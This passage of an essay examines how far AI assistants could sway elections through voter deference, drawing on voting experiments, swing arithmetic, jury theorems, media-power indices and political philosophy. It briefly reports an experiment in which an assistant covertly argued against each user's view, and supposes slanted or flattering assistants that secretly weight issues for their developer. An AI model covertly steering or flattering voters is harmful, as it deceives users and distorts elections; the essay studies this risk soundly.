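Nearly all the experiments measure persuasion, not deference. Researchers assign the AI a side and test whether its arguments persuade users. A voter who defers doesn't need an argument. Someone who knows nothing about a local judge might ask an assistant whether to keep the judge in office, be told "yes" and vote that way. The assistant's answer determined that vote, but a survey might find no change in the voter's political opinions.

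The size of a persuasive effect therefore doesn't show how much voters defer to an assistant. They could defer heavily even if the effect is small, and a large effect may come from people who heard good reasons and weighed them carefully before changing their minds.

The budget task that Fisher and colleagues set comes closer than most to testing deference to AI advice. Participants submitted a plan for dividing the money and got feedback from the model. In this task, 48 percent asked for the model's opinion, compared with about 6 percent when they were learning about an unfamiliar topic. People seem more willing to ask an AI what it thinks when they have to make a decision. Their final budgets moved toward the model's hidden slant, but the experiment cannot separate participants who found its reasons convincing from those who copied its numbers. The budget was also imaginary, so a bad choice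 had no consequences for them.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied a real election. In October 2024, they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each voter one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult BallotBot, a chatbot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide, and the other half had the guide itself.

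BallotBot helped people find information. Its users answered about 89 percent of detailed questions correctly, compared with 76 percent for those with the guide, and were about half as likely to feel highly certain of a wrong answer. A week later, when nobody could look anything up, the two groups scored the same. Many people had evidently used the chatbot to find answers rather than to learn them. Voters filling out a ballot with an assistant open would probably do the same.

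The researchers found no clear effect on whether people voted or how. But only 913 participants answered the survey after the election, and the results for each measure rest on between 218 and 262 people:

| Measure | Effect of BallotBot on voting yes | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | +1 percentage point | −10 to +12 |
| Rent control | +9 percentage points | −5 to +22 |
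| Theft and drug crimes | +9 percentage points | −3 to +21 |

These intervals are wide enough to include both no effect of BallotBot on votes and an effect large enough to change the result of a close contest. Both groups also got their information from the same official document, so the experiment compares two ways of delivering the same material and provides little evidence about a chatbot that favours one side.

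A Stanford team came closer to measuring choices between candidates when it tested an AI voter guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Stanford Impact Labs says the guide was based on material from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections. Compared with people who relied on their usual sources, those who used the guide chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences, were more likely to say they would vote, and felt less hostility toward the other party.

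The guide therefore seems to have changed which candidates some people preferred, though nobody had instructed it to persuade them. This was probably an improvement for those voters, since their choices moved toward their stated views. But users rated the guide as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. A slightly slanted guide might have received the same ratings, and its users would have had little reason to question the candidates it matched them with.

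## How far could one widely followed adviser swing an election?

At today's level of use, one slanted assistant could probably shift an election's margin by less than a percentage point. If a fifth of voters followed the assistant's recommendation, a candidate who would have lost by 25 points could tie. Both figures are calculated from assumed inputs, since nobody has yet measured how many votes an assistant has changed.

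### An estimate for today

The share of votes that a slant moves is the product of three smaller shares:

votes moved = share of voters who consult the assistant × share of those who follow its recommendation × share of followers whose vote the slant changes

The slant changes a follower's vote only if it changed which candidate the assistant named and the follower would otherwise have voted for someone else. Suppose 15 percent of voters consult the assistant, 10 percent of them follow its advice, and the slant changes the votes of 20 percent of those followers. Then 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.003, so the slant changes 0.3 percent of all votes. In a two-candidate race, each changed vote subtracts one from one candidate's total and adds one to the other's, so the margin shifts by 0.6 percentage points.

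The 15 percent is the share of voters in Change Research's poll who expected to use a chatbot. It is generous, since Pew's later figure for actual use, across all chatbots, was 8 percent. The other two inputs are assumptions with very little evidence behind them. Varying them changes the shift in the margin a great deal:

| Share of users who follow | Slant changes 10% of followers' votes | 20% | 50% |
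|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 7.5 points |

Using Pew's 8 percent cuts every number in the table by almost half. To reverse the Los Angeles mayoral result, an adviser would have had to move 2.7 percent of votes. An adviser consulted by 15 percent of voters would have done so if 45 percent of them had followed its advice and its slant had changed the votes of 40 percent of those followers. That combination seems very unlikely today.

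The formula leaves out turnout. The petition experiments suggest that an assistant might bring people to the polls who would otherwise have stayed at home. Each of these people adds one vote to the margin, while someone who switches candidates changes it by two.

It also ignores people who never use the assistant but hear from those who do. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI rewrites people's posts, pulling each one slightly toward its own position. People give some weight to their original opinion and the rest to what they read. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.5, and the weight on the original opinion is 20 percent. If the AI pulls each post a tenth of the way toward 1, a single rewrite moves the opinion a post expresses from 0.50 to 0.55, but people's opinions eventually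 settle at about 0.64. The shift is almost three times as large because people keep reading one another's rewritten posts. The model is about posts rather than ballot advice, but voters also repeat recommendations to their friends.

### If many voters followed one recommendation

Suppose that 20 percent of voters do whatever one adviser recommends. The other candidate can then win votes only from the remaining 80 percent, and needs 50/80, or 62.5 percent, of them to tie. In general, if a share *d* of voters follows the adviser, the other candidate needs 0.5/(1 − *d*) of everyone else:

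| Share who follow the adviser | What the other candidate needs from the rest |
|---|---|
| 2% | 51.0% |
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 33.3% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% |

If 20 percent of voters follow the adviser and would otherwise have voted like everyone else, their support turns a 62.5–37.5 defeat into a tie. This switches 12.5 percent of all votes, about 40 times the share in the estimate for today.

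The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that a small bloc can decide an election if the other voters choose independently and at random. With a million such voters, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of √1,000,000, or 1,000 votes. A bloc of 2,000 people who vote together, about 0.2 percent of the electorate, shifts the gap by two standard deviations, so its side wins about 97.7 percent of the time.

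Real electorates are much less fragile because people don't vote like independent coin tosses. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) points out that Penrose's result assumes people vote independently. In practice, a recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and most people in a partisan contest start with a firm preference. Results therefore vary much more than coin tosses would. A million coin tosses would almost always produce a gap of less than 0.3 percentage points. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) calculates that the gap between the two main parties had a standard deviation of 12.1 points over 50 years of US presidential elections.

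If results among the other million voters varied that much around a tie, the bloc of 2,000 would be on the winning side only 50.7 percent of the time. To win 97.7 percent of elections, it would need about 242,000 members, or just under 20 percent of all voters. An adviser followed by 20 percent of voters would therefore have about as much power in a realistic electorate as Penrose's bloc has among voters who choose at random.

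With the same spread, today's estimate, a slant of 0.6 points toward one party, would change the winner in about 2 percent of elections, those the party would otherwise have lost by less than 0.6 points. But a widely used assistant advises on thousands of contests on the same day. If 1,000 of them varied this much and the slant favoured the same party in all of them, it would change about 20 results. The number would be lower if many seats were safe, and higher if people relied more on the assistant in obscure races, as Anthropic's Election Day data suggest they do.

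### Crowds that share an adviser

The argument so far doesn't depend on whether the adviser recommends the better candidate. An electorate can make worse decisions when some of its members start following an adviser, even if the adviser is much more accurate than they are.

The reason comes from a theorem by the 18th-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose that one of two candidates is better and that each voter is somewhat more likely than not to choose that candidate. If voters make their mistakes independently, the majority is more accurate than any one of them. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, works through an example with three voters, each right two-thirds of the time. All three are right with probability 8/27 and exactly two with probability 12/27, so the majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74 percent.

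Larger groups do much better. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Now suppose that some of them copy an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time:

| Voters who copy the adviser | Majority is right when the adviser is wrong | Majority is right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | 99.3% |
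| 91 | 50% | 95% |
| 200 | almost never | 90% |

With 200 followers, the average voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 62 percent because the followers have improved so much. But the electorate is now wrong as often as the adviser, ten percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. When the adviser makes a mistake, all 200 followers make it too, and the correct majority among the other 801 voters is too small to offset their votes.

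The change happens at a fairly low level of deference. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) sets out a version of the theorem in which each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. However bad the leader, a large electorate is still certain to get the right answer as long as that probability is below Δp/(1 + Δp), where Δp is the average difference between an independent voter's probability of choosing the right option and that of choosing any other. If voters are right 55 percent of the time and wrong 45 percent, Δp is 0.10 and the limit is 0.10/1.10, or about 9 percent.

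Deference of this size might be hard to detect from the votes. Karge shows that if the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader. At the 9 percent limit, the correlation is about 0.008.

Deference can improve the result when voters would otherwise choose badly. If the 1,001 voters know nothing about two judges and choose at random, the majority is right half the time. If 200 of them follow the adviser instead, this rises to 90 percent. If a misleading campaign has left each voter right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong without the adviser, but right 90 percent of the time with the 200 followers. With 1,001 voters, the adviser helps if individual accuracy is below about 52 percent.

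The case for an AI adviser is therefore strongest in obscure contests, where voters know least. But the calculation works only if the adviser really is right 90 percent of the time.

The theorem also overstates the accuracy of electorates that have no AI. Voters already share newspapers, parties and prejudices, so their mistakes were never independent, and the 99.9 percent figure does not describe past elections. An assistant that replaced one dominant television channel might do no additional harm. Many elections also have no correct answer for the majority to find, because voters want different things.

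Estlund argues that Condorcet's jury theorem can hold even when voters follow an opinion leader. The theorem requires only that one voter's chance of being right doesn't depend on whether another is right, and two voters can meet this condition while relying on the same leader. In Estlund's example, the leader is right 80 percent of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60 percent of the time and are each right 60 percent of the time. Both are right in 36 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6), as independence requires. Without the leader, each would have been right only 55 percent of the time.

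Voters who defer can stay independent only if they choose well when to do so. Suppose a newspaper is right 70 percent of the time, and a reader agrees with a random seven in ten of its editorials. The reader is right 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Estlund shows that independence survives only if the reader is right at least 70 percent of the time. The reader might manage this by knowing the paper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it. A voter who always follows a fallible leader breaks independence, however good the leader is.

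This defence does little to justify mass deference to an AI. If voters' mistakes are unrelated to each other, at most 1/*r*² voters can each be correlated with the same fallible leader, where *r* is the correlation between a voter's being right and the leader's being right. In Estlund's example *r* is about 0.10, so the arrangement works for at most 96 voters. For a million voters, *r* could be no higher than 0.001, which is hardly deference. Estlund's argument supports checking an assistant's answer against what one knows, but not simply copying it.

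A more reliable leader can be worse for the group. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) shows that the theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable, and concludes that for this kind of democracy "good leaders may be bad". People have more reason to follow an adviser with a good record, so the adviser's remaining mistakes are more likely to decide the election.

Consulting several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. Three advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time will all be wrong on one question in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they always make the same mistakes. A voter sees the same unanimous answer either way. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) warns that people may therefore trust unanimous AI advice more than they should. The Japanese audit, in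 which rival companies' models converged on the Communists, suggests this concern is realistic.

### Prat's index of media power

Economists have faced a similar problem with newspapers and television. Andrea Prat of Columbia University defines a media organization's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if its reporting were unbiased. Because nobody knows in advance how voters would react to attempted manipulation, Prat calculates the worst case.

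The calculation starts with attention. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that voter's attention, and a source's attention share, *a*, is its average across all voters. Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, give the simplest derivation. Suppose a candidate would win a share *s* of the votes under unbiased reporting, and a media company wants the opponent to win. In the worst case, the company controls a share of votes equal to its attention share, which leaves the candidate with (1 − *a*)*s*. The company can force a tie if

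(1 − *a*) × *s* = 1/2

The original lead was 2*s* − 1, so the largest lead that the company can overcome is

power = *a*/(1 − *a*)

The arithmetic is the same as for the adviser with a 20 percent following. With *a* = 0.2, *s* is 62.5 percent and the power is 25 points.

The formula rests on pessimistic assumptions. The owner wants only to elect a particular candidate and doesn't care about profit or reputation. Voters take the news at face value, remember very little of it and never switch to another source. Other media do not respond.

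Prat used a 2012 survey of Americans' news habits to estimate a power of 22 percent for News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal. As Prat explains in *Can we measure media power?*, News Corp could therefore have reversed a 61–39 result by moving 11 percent of the votes. The figure was a limit on the company's potential influence rather than an estimate of its actual influence. A later study by Kennedy and Prat, which used 2017 data from 36 countries, put News Corp at 11.6 percent and Facebook at about half that, according to Kurczy's *Who Controls the Votes?* (2018). The two surveys asked different questions, so News Corp's power may not have fallen.

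A more realistic version assumes that only a share *v* of voters naively take biased news at face value. The power is then *va*/(1 − *va*). Prat estimated *v* from a study of how Fox News affected the 2000 presidential election and concluded that 91.5 percent of voters were immune. That cuts News Corp's power to between one and two points and gives it a 9 percent chance of being able to swing a presidential election. The 9 percent includes close wins for either party. An owner that always backed the same party could swing only half of these elections, because its party would have won the other half anyway.

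But the share of naive voters is very uncertain. When Prat repeated the exercise with a different study of Fox News, the estimate rose from 8.5 percent to over 80 percent.

A survey could apply the index to assistants by adding each of them to the list of sources people use. The inputs below are invented, apart from Pew's 8 percent and Prat's 8.5 percent:

| Situation | Attention share | Power if all voters are naive | Power if 8.5% are naive |
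|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of voters use AI as one of four sources, and half of them use the same assistant | 1% | 1.0 points | 0.09 points |
| 60% of voters use the same assistant as one of two sources | 30% | 43 points | 2.6 points |

The range in the second row is very wide, so the result depends at least as much on whether voters question the assistant's advice as on how many of them use the assistant.

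The index would need some changes to fit assistants. It gives every source equal weight, but a voter might follow the governor's race on television for months and ask only an assistant about the judges, so it would be better to calculate a separate attention share for each contest. Assistants also summarize other people's journalism. Google News relied on other people's journalism too, but Prat counted it as an independent source because it could still choose which stories to favour. By that logic, the AI summaries in search results would count toward Google's share, which could make Google far more powerful than a count of chatbot users suggests.

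### Measured effects of slanted media

Fox News offers the best comparison, because it reached some American towns years before others. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2006) compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that, between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got the channel than in similar towns that did not. Since only about 35 percent of households could receive it, the national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. That was probably enough to decide the extremely close 2000 election.

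Fox News's effect on voting seems to have grown. People watch a channel more when it has a lower number in the cable lineup, and these numbers had little to do with local politics. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used this in *Bias in Cable News* to estimate that without Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. They attribute the increase to a larger audience and a more conservative slant. The later figures come from a model of how viewers' opinions change over time, so they depend more on assumptions than the comparison of towns does. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, also find that Fox News helped Republicans at several levels of government over the following decade.

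These results make the estimate for today look plausible. That estimate implies that a slanted assistant changes the votes of 2 percent of the people who consult it (0.10 × 0.20). DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, and up to 30 percent by other measures of its audience. But many of those viewers had watched the channel regularly, sometimes for years, while many people consult an assistant about an election only a few times.

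Fox News also had effects that counting changed recommendations would not capture. It increased turnout, particularly in Democratic-leaning districts, and helped Republican Senate candidates whom it barely covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that it shifted viewers' politics in general. The eight-week experiment found almost no such shift from an assistant, but Fox News built its influence over years.

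Other slanted media have had much less effect. Prat cites a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 that ruled out even moderate changes in the parties' vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed. Prat also cites a study of newspaper endorsements, the traditional form of advice most like an assistant's recommendation. It found that an endorsement's effect depended on the paper's credibility, and Martin and Yurukoglu note that it also found that unexpected endorsements won votes. Readers apparently learn little when a paper endorses its usual party.

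## When does informing a voter become deciding for the voter?

An assistant informs a voter when its answer depends on the facts and on what the voter wants. It starts to decide for the voter when the answer also depends on what the developer wants. Two questions help to tell these apart:

1. If the voter had different values, would the answer change to match them?
2. If the developer had different political preferences, would the answer change?

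A recommendation that serves the voter should get a yes and then a no. The table applies the questions to some examples, including the invented housing dispute between Alvarez and Brandt:

| Advice | Would different voter values change it? | Would different developer preferences change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a polling place | No | No |
| Claude's advice to Mia Taylor to vote for Karen Bass | Yes, because Taylor wanted to stop a Republican | Probably not |
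| "Brandt is better on housing", from an assistant whose developer favours sources that support construction | No | Yes |
| A party recommendation that secretly counts immigration three times as heavily as the voter asked | Yes | Yes, if the developer chose the extra weight |

The last example is the hardest to notice, because the recommendation does respond to what the voter says.

The answer also has to change in the direction the voter's values support. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, the assistant argued against each user's view of a universal basic income. Its arguments changed with the user's values, but only to oppose them.

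Some bad advice passes the test. An assistant that flatters everyone follows each voter's values closely but may leave the voter no better informed. Accidental bias can also pass, as Gemini's skew towards the AfD would if Google never intended it. A stricter version of the second question would therefore cover all the developer's choices, including those with no political motive.

### Values the voter never stated

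The test is hardest to apply when the voter's values don't settle how to vote. In *Use AI This Election*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking Claude for the candidates' policies and endorsements in each race of California's June 2026 primary, and for advice. He told Claude that he was a centrist liberal who wanted more housing and was wary of government overreach, and he named three favourite political writers, including Kelsey Piper.

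Claude worked out what Piper would want from a state superintendent of schools, including phonics-based reading lessons and openness to charter schools. No candidate was best on both. Al Muratsuchi had co-written a law that funded phonics, while Gus Mattammal was closer to Piper on school choice. Claude treated phonics as the decisive issue, doubted that Mattammal could get much done without political allies, and recommended Muratsuchi.

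Alexander had never ranked phonics against school choice, so Claude had to do it for him, as any adviser would have. Piper's writing gave Claude some grounds for its ranking, but Claude's training or the sources it found could also have affected the result, and Alexander couldn't tell these influences apart.

He could at least see the ranking and overrule it, because Claude explained what kind of voter might prefer Mattammal. On a property tax for community colleges, Claude leaned towards yes but added that a voter who thought badly run institutions should face budget discipline could reasonably vote no. It also pointed out that a flooring company with contracts from the colleges had given about half of the yes campaign's money. This kind of advice lets voters ask the first question for themselves, since they can see which of their values would change the answer.

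Other assumptions became clear only afterwards. Claude treated Alexander as a single-issue voter on housing and growth, and leaned away from Republicans, probably because he had called himself liberal. It also tended to ignore candidates with no chance of winning, though he likes to vote for them in unimportant races.

Finally, he asked Claude to make recommendations as if it knew nothing about him. Four recommendations changed, and he preferred three of the new ones. Perhaps he had described himself poorly, or perhaps Claude's new answers persuaded him.

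This is a bigger problem for someone with no settled values, such as Lauren, a fictional Welsh lorry driver who was given different party suggestions by ChatGPT and Grok. An assistant could help her work out what she cares about, but its choice of questions and examples would affect what she concluded. The assistant might then recommend a party that fit her values perfectly, even though it had shaped those values a few minutes earlier.

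### Questions and weights on Smartvote

Voting advice applications ask voters directly about each issue, but someone has to choose the questions and the formula that turns answers into recommendations. In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) measured how these choices affect recommendations on Smartvote, which up to 20 percent of eligible Swiss voters used in 2023. They took voters' and candidates' real answers to its 75 questions, changed one feature of the site at a time, and recalculated each party's share of the top recommendations.

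| What the designer changes | Largest increase in a party's share of top recommendations |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the questions that suit the party best | 261% |
| Uses a different method of matching voters with candidates | 105% |
| Changes the numbers behind "more important" and "less important" | about 15% |

A 261 percent increase means the party appears 3.6 times as often. The figures are the largest gains each change could give a party. The researchers did not find that Smartvote had tried to favour anyone.

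When a voter marks a question as more important, Smartvote doubles its weight. Multiplying the weight by ten instead would help parties on the left and right, and a multiplier close to one would help the centre. Voters can look up the numbers on the site's "About" page, but they don't see them beside the questions.

Smartvote squares the differences between a voter's answers and a candidate's before adding them up, which can change which candidate ranks closest to the voter. Suppose 0 means no, 100 means yes, and a voter answers 100 to one question and 0 to another. One candidate answers "yes" (100) to both, and a second answers "rather yes" (75) to both. Without squaring, the candidates would tie, because each one's differences add up to 100. With squaring, the totals are 10,000 for the first and 6,250 for the second, so the second ranks closer.

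- Adding the plain differences puts both candidates at a distance of 100 (0 + 100 and 25 + 75).
- Squaring them puts the first at √(0² + 100²) = 100 and the second at √(25² + 75²) ≈ 79.

The second candidate therefore ranks higher on Smartvote simply for answering more cautiously. If all of a party's candidates softened their answers like this, its share of recommendations would rise by 207 percent on average. With plain differences, which the Wahl-O-Mat uses, the rise would be 46 percent. Yet the two methods matched voters with the party they said they preferred almost equally well (41.0 and 41.8 percent). Accuracy therefore gives a designer little reason to prefer either method, even though the choice affects which parties gain.

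Outsiders could discover all this because Smartvote publishes its method and its operator shared the data. The operator then began to review several possible fixes, including another measure of distance. Outsiders can't check an AI assistant's choice of issues and weights in this way. Voters can ask the assistant for its reasons, but its explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

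### Whether assistants inform people

Assistants seem to help people learn facts. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the United Kingdom to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used a chatbot and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects.

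Doing research helped people tell true statements from false ones. On a seven-point scale, the gap between their agreement with true and with false statements grew by 0.26 points more on the subjects they researched than on the others. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers treat the two tools as equivalent, but the interval extends beyond the range they had defined in advance as negligible, which was within 0.05 points of zero, so either tool could still have a small advantage.

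Researching an issue also moved people towards progressive opinions, by about the same amount in both groups. Learning about an issue can therefore shift votes to the left or right without the assistant's developer having caused it, so such a shift among an assistant's users doesn't by itself show that the assistant is deciding for them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports further tests with 1,711 people, in which researchers told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user. Neither instruction made a detectable difference, even though such instructions strongly moved opinions in other experiments. But the researchers chose at random which side the persuasive version argued for, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. The paper also cautions that the sessions were short and that newer models may behave differently.

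People's own reports of learning are weaker evidence. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) found that users of a chatbot built on a voting advice application largely agreed that they understood politics better. Those who already liked AI reported larger gains, so the ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm for the technology.

AI advice can steer how voters weigh the facts even when they know them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares AI's influence with that of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions competing experts and discusses the issues in small groups. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

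The team recruited 4,088 Americans and had each of them talk to one of six models, none of which had been told to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals had appeared in deliberative polls between 2019 and 2023 and covered subjects such as taxes, energy and voting rules.

The policy conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the travel conversations did not. The six models had similar effects, with no significant overall difference.

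The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left the gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, though they did not test this explanation.

These results are encouraging about how assistants behave when nobody has told them to take a side. But half of the 12 topics were about chatbots, and none involved choosing a candidate. The match with the polls also covers only the direction of the change. A person could reach the same conclusion as a deliberative poll by copying the assistant, without considering any of the reasons.

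### The case for following a better adviser

Someone who defers to an assistant may still be pursuing their own ends. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked when it could be justified to subject one's will to another person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out his answer. Normally, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Raz added three further points:

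- An authority should base its directives on reasons its followers already have.
- A directive replaces those reasons, so followers shouldn't count them a second time.
- None of this applies where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well.

Suppose a voter wants a competent water board and has ten minutes to decide how to vote. If the voter alone would pick the better candidate 55 percent of the time and an assistant would do so 80 percent of the time, following the assistant serves the voter's own aim. Raz's requirement about reasons is close to the first question in the test. An assistant that recommended candidates for the developer's benefit would fail it.

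Raz was mainly concerned with authorities that impose duties, such as governments. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions but doesn't owe the adviser obedience. Voters don't owe an assistant obedience either, so Raz's account can at most show when it is reasonable for them to follow its advice.

On this account, the answer can differ between voters and between contests. Alexander graded Claude on ten races he found difficult. It recommended the candidate he voted for in five and his second choice in three, and in the other two he disagreed but understood its reasoning. If he didn't have an hour or two for research, he would trust Claude over a newspaper endorsement or a party-line vote. The grades probably overstate how well Claude did, since he used its research to make the choices he then graded it against. He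 also rejected its first choice in half the races, so his experience supports using an assistant for research more than it supports deference.

In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andrew Hall imagines AI that helps citizens and governments understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. Each citizen could have a tireless delegate that watches council meetings, tracks what representatives do between elections and suggests how to vote. Politicians can now get away with a lot because voters are too busy to watch them. Hall cites research in which more intensive newspaper coverage made voters better informed and legislators work harder, and he thinks AI could multiply these benefits.

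Hall also admits that current delegates would not be good enough. In an experiment with shareholder votes, AI reproduced professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped its answer. The company that makes the model can also change a delegate's behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told a delegate to file a complaint against the company that made it. He wants delegates to have something like a trustee's duty to the user, with technical safeguards that would reveal any breach.

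Without such safeguards, voters may be unable to tell whether an assistant meets Raz's standard. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that people often can't know this, partly because it can be unclear what would count as doing better. This is a serious difficulty for voting advice because voters never see how the losing candidate would have governed.

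Some people would object to deference even if the adviser had a perfect record. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held that everyone has a duty to always act on their own moral judgement. On Raz's account, one could reply that people can freely choose to let someone else judge certain matters. But Raz exempts matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and voting may be one of them, since elections are partly meant to find out what citizens think. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that good outcomes can't fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. The exemption seems more convincing for a referendum on abortion than for a water board election.

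### Power that nobody has used

Even if an assistant is fair, its developer may be able to make it unfair later. The political philosopher Philip Pettit objects to such power whether or not anyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a kind master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. They still aren't free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

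On this view, training an assistant to be even-handed is like making the master kinder, which improves his behavior but leaves his power intact. To reduce domination, a society would have to limit what developers can do to political answers or make voters less dependent on those answers.

Unlike a slave, who can't leave, a voter can ignore an assistant. Domination comes in degrees, and a company has very little power over voters if few of them follow its advice. But ignoring the assistant only partly protects a voter, because even someone who never uses AI lives under the government that other people elect, and so remains subject to a developer that could swing the election.

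Philosophers disagree about whether unused power is enough for domination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) notes. Some critics think Pettit is really concerned with how secure people are against interference. If they are right, voters would have much less reason to complain about a developer with strong protections against tampering.

Views also differ on which kinds of control would make the power acceptable. Some require rules that everyone knows and that reliably constrain whoever holds the power, while others require control by the people affected. The principles that AI companies publish for their models don't yet meet either standard because, as Hall points out, each company writes, interprets and enforces its own principles and can rewrite them whenever it wants.

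Deference could also leave voters without reasons to give one another. Supporters of deliberative democracy want citizens to exchange reasons and revise their views, as well as vote. A voter who has copied a name from an assistant can't explain the choice to a neighbour, so the neighbour can't point out a mistake in it.

Voters can follow someone else's judgement without that person deciding for them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure, hears from advocates and experts, and writes a statement for all voters. Some voters may simply trust the panel, but its reasons are public and anyone can challenge them.

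The loss is probably small at present, because most people don't ask assistants for a verdict. Zu found that 89.5 percent of users' political messages involved looking for information, writing or working on documents. But voters may not remember an explanation they have read. BallotBot's users lost their knowledge advantage within a week.

### Parties, unions and newspapers

Parties, unions and newspapers have long told people how to vote, so a reader may fairly ask why an assistant should be held to a higher standard. A newspaper endorsement does worse on the test's two questions than a responsive assistant does, because it gives every reader the same answer whatever their values, and a new owner can reverse it.

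Voters' values influence which traditional advisers they follow. A nurse may follow the nurses' union because it shares her interests. But people often choose an AI assistant because it is good at homework or spreadsheets and only later ask it about judicial candidates, so their political values may have had nothing to do with the choice.

An endorser's declared allegiance is useful even to voters who oppose it. Claude treated the California Teachers Association's support for one candidate for superintendent as a reason for Alexander to skip him. A recommendation from an AI assistant contains no comparable signal about whose interests it serves. Many broadcasters and newspapers also present themselves as impartial, so this problem isn't unique to AI.

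An assistant's apparent neutrality probably does make a difference. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed people just after the 2024 British election, and 62 percent of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them neutral. The experiment on economic misconceptions suggests that such users may be less guarded against a slant than readers of a union leaflet, though their trust does no harm if the assistant really is even-handed.

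Plurality has protected electorates better than it has protected individual voters. Newspapers with opposing loyalties partly offset one another across a country, but many towns had only one paper, and a union member might hear only one recommendation. Several companies offer assistants, but DeliberationBench and the Japanese audit suggest that their products may not differ much. Similarity is harmless if the models are all responding to the same good evidence, but not if they share a mistake.

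Political endorsements are public, so rivals can read, quote and attack them before election day. An AI assistant advises each user in private and may word its answer differently every time, so a candidate it treats unfairly may never find out. Accountability is a less clear difference. Party leaders answer to voters and union leaders to their members, but a newspaper's owner may answer to neither.

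## Can an AI assistant be politically neutral?

An AI assistant can be neutral by some reasonable standards but not by all of them at once, because they require different answers to the same question. A developer that promises neutrality still has to choose what the word means, and that choice can affect how people vote. Philosophers have had similar trouble defining neutrality for governments. Gaus complains in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of them know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what "it" is.

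### One law, six standards

Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether a proposed state law requiring voters to show photo ID is fair. Suppose also that 4 percent of the state's registered voters have no accepted ID, that the state has found two cases of impersonation at the polls in ten years, and that good studies of similar laws have found little effect on turnout.

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. He was writing about the state, but the same distinctions can apply to a company. People who argue about AI also use "neutral" to mean balance between parties, agreement with expert evidence, or fairness as users perceive it.

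| Kind of neutrality | What it requires | Answer about the ID law |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The same rule for all comparable questions | Three arguments for the law and three against, as for any disputed law |
| Aim | No intention to help one side | Almost anything, if the developer didn't choose it to help one side |
| Effect | Each side keeps the support it had | Nothing that would win over more people to one side than to the other |
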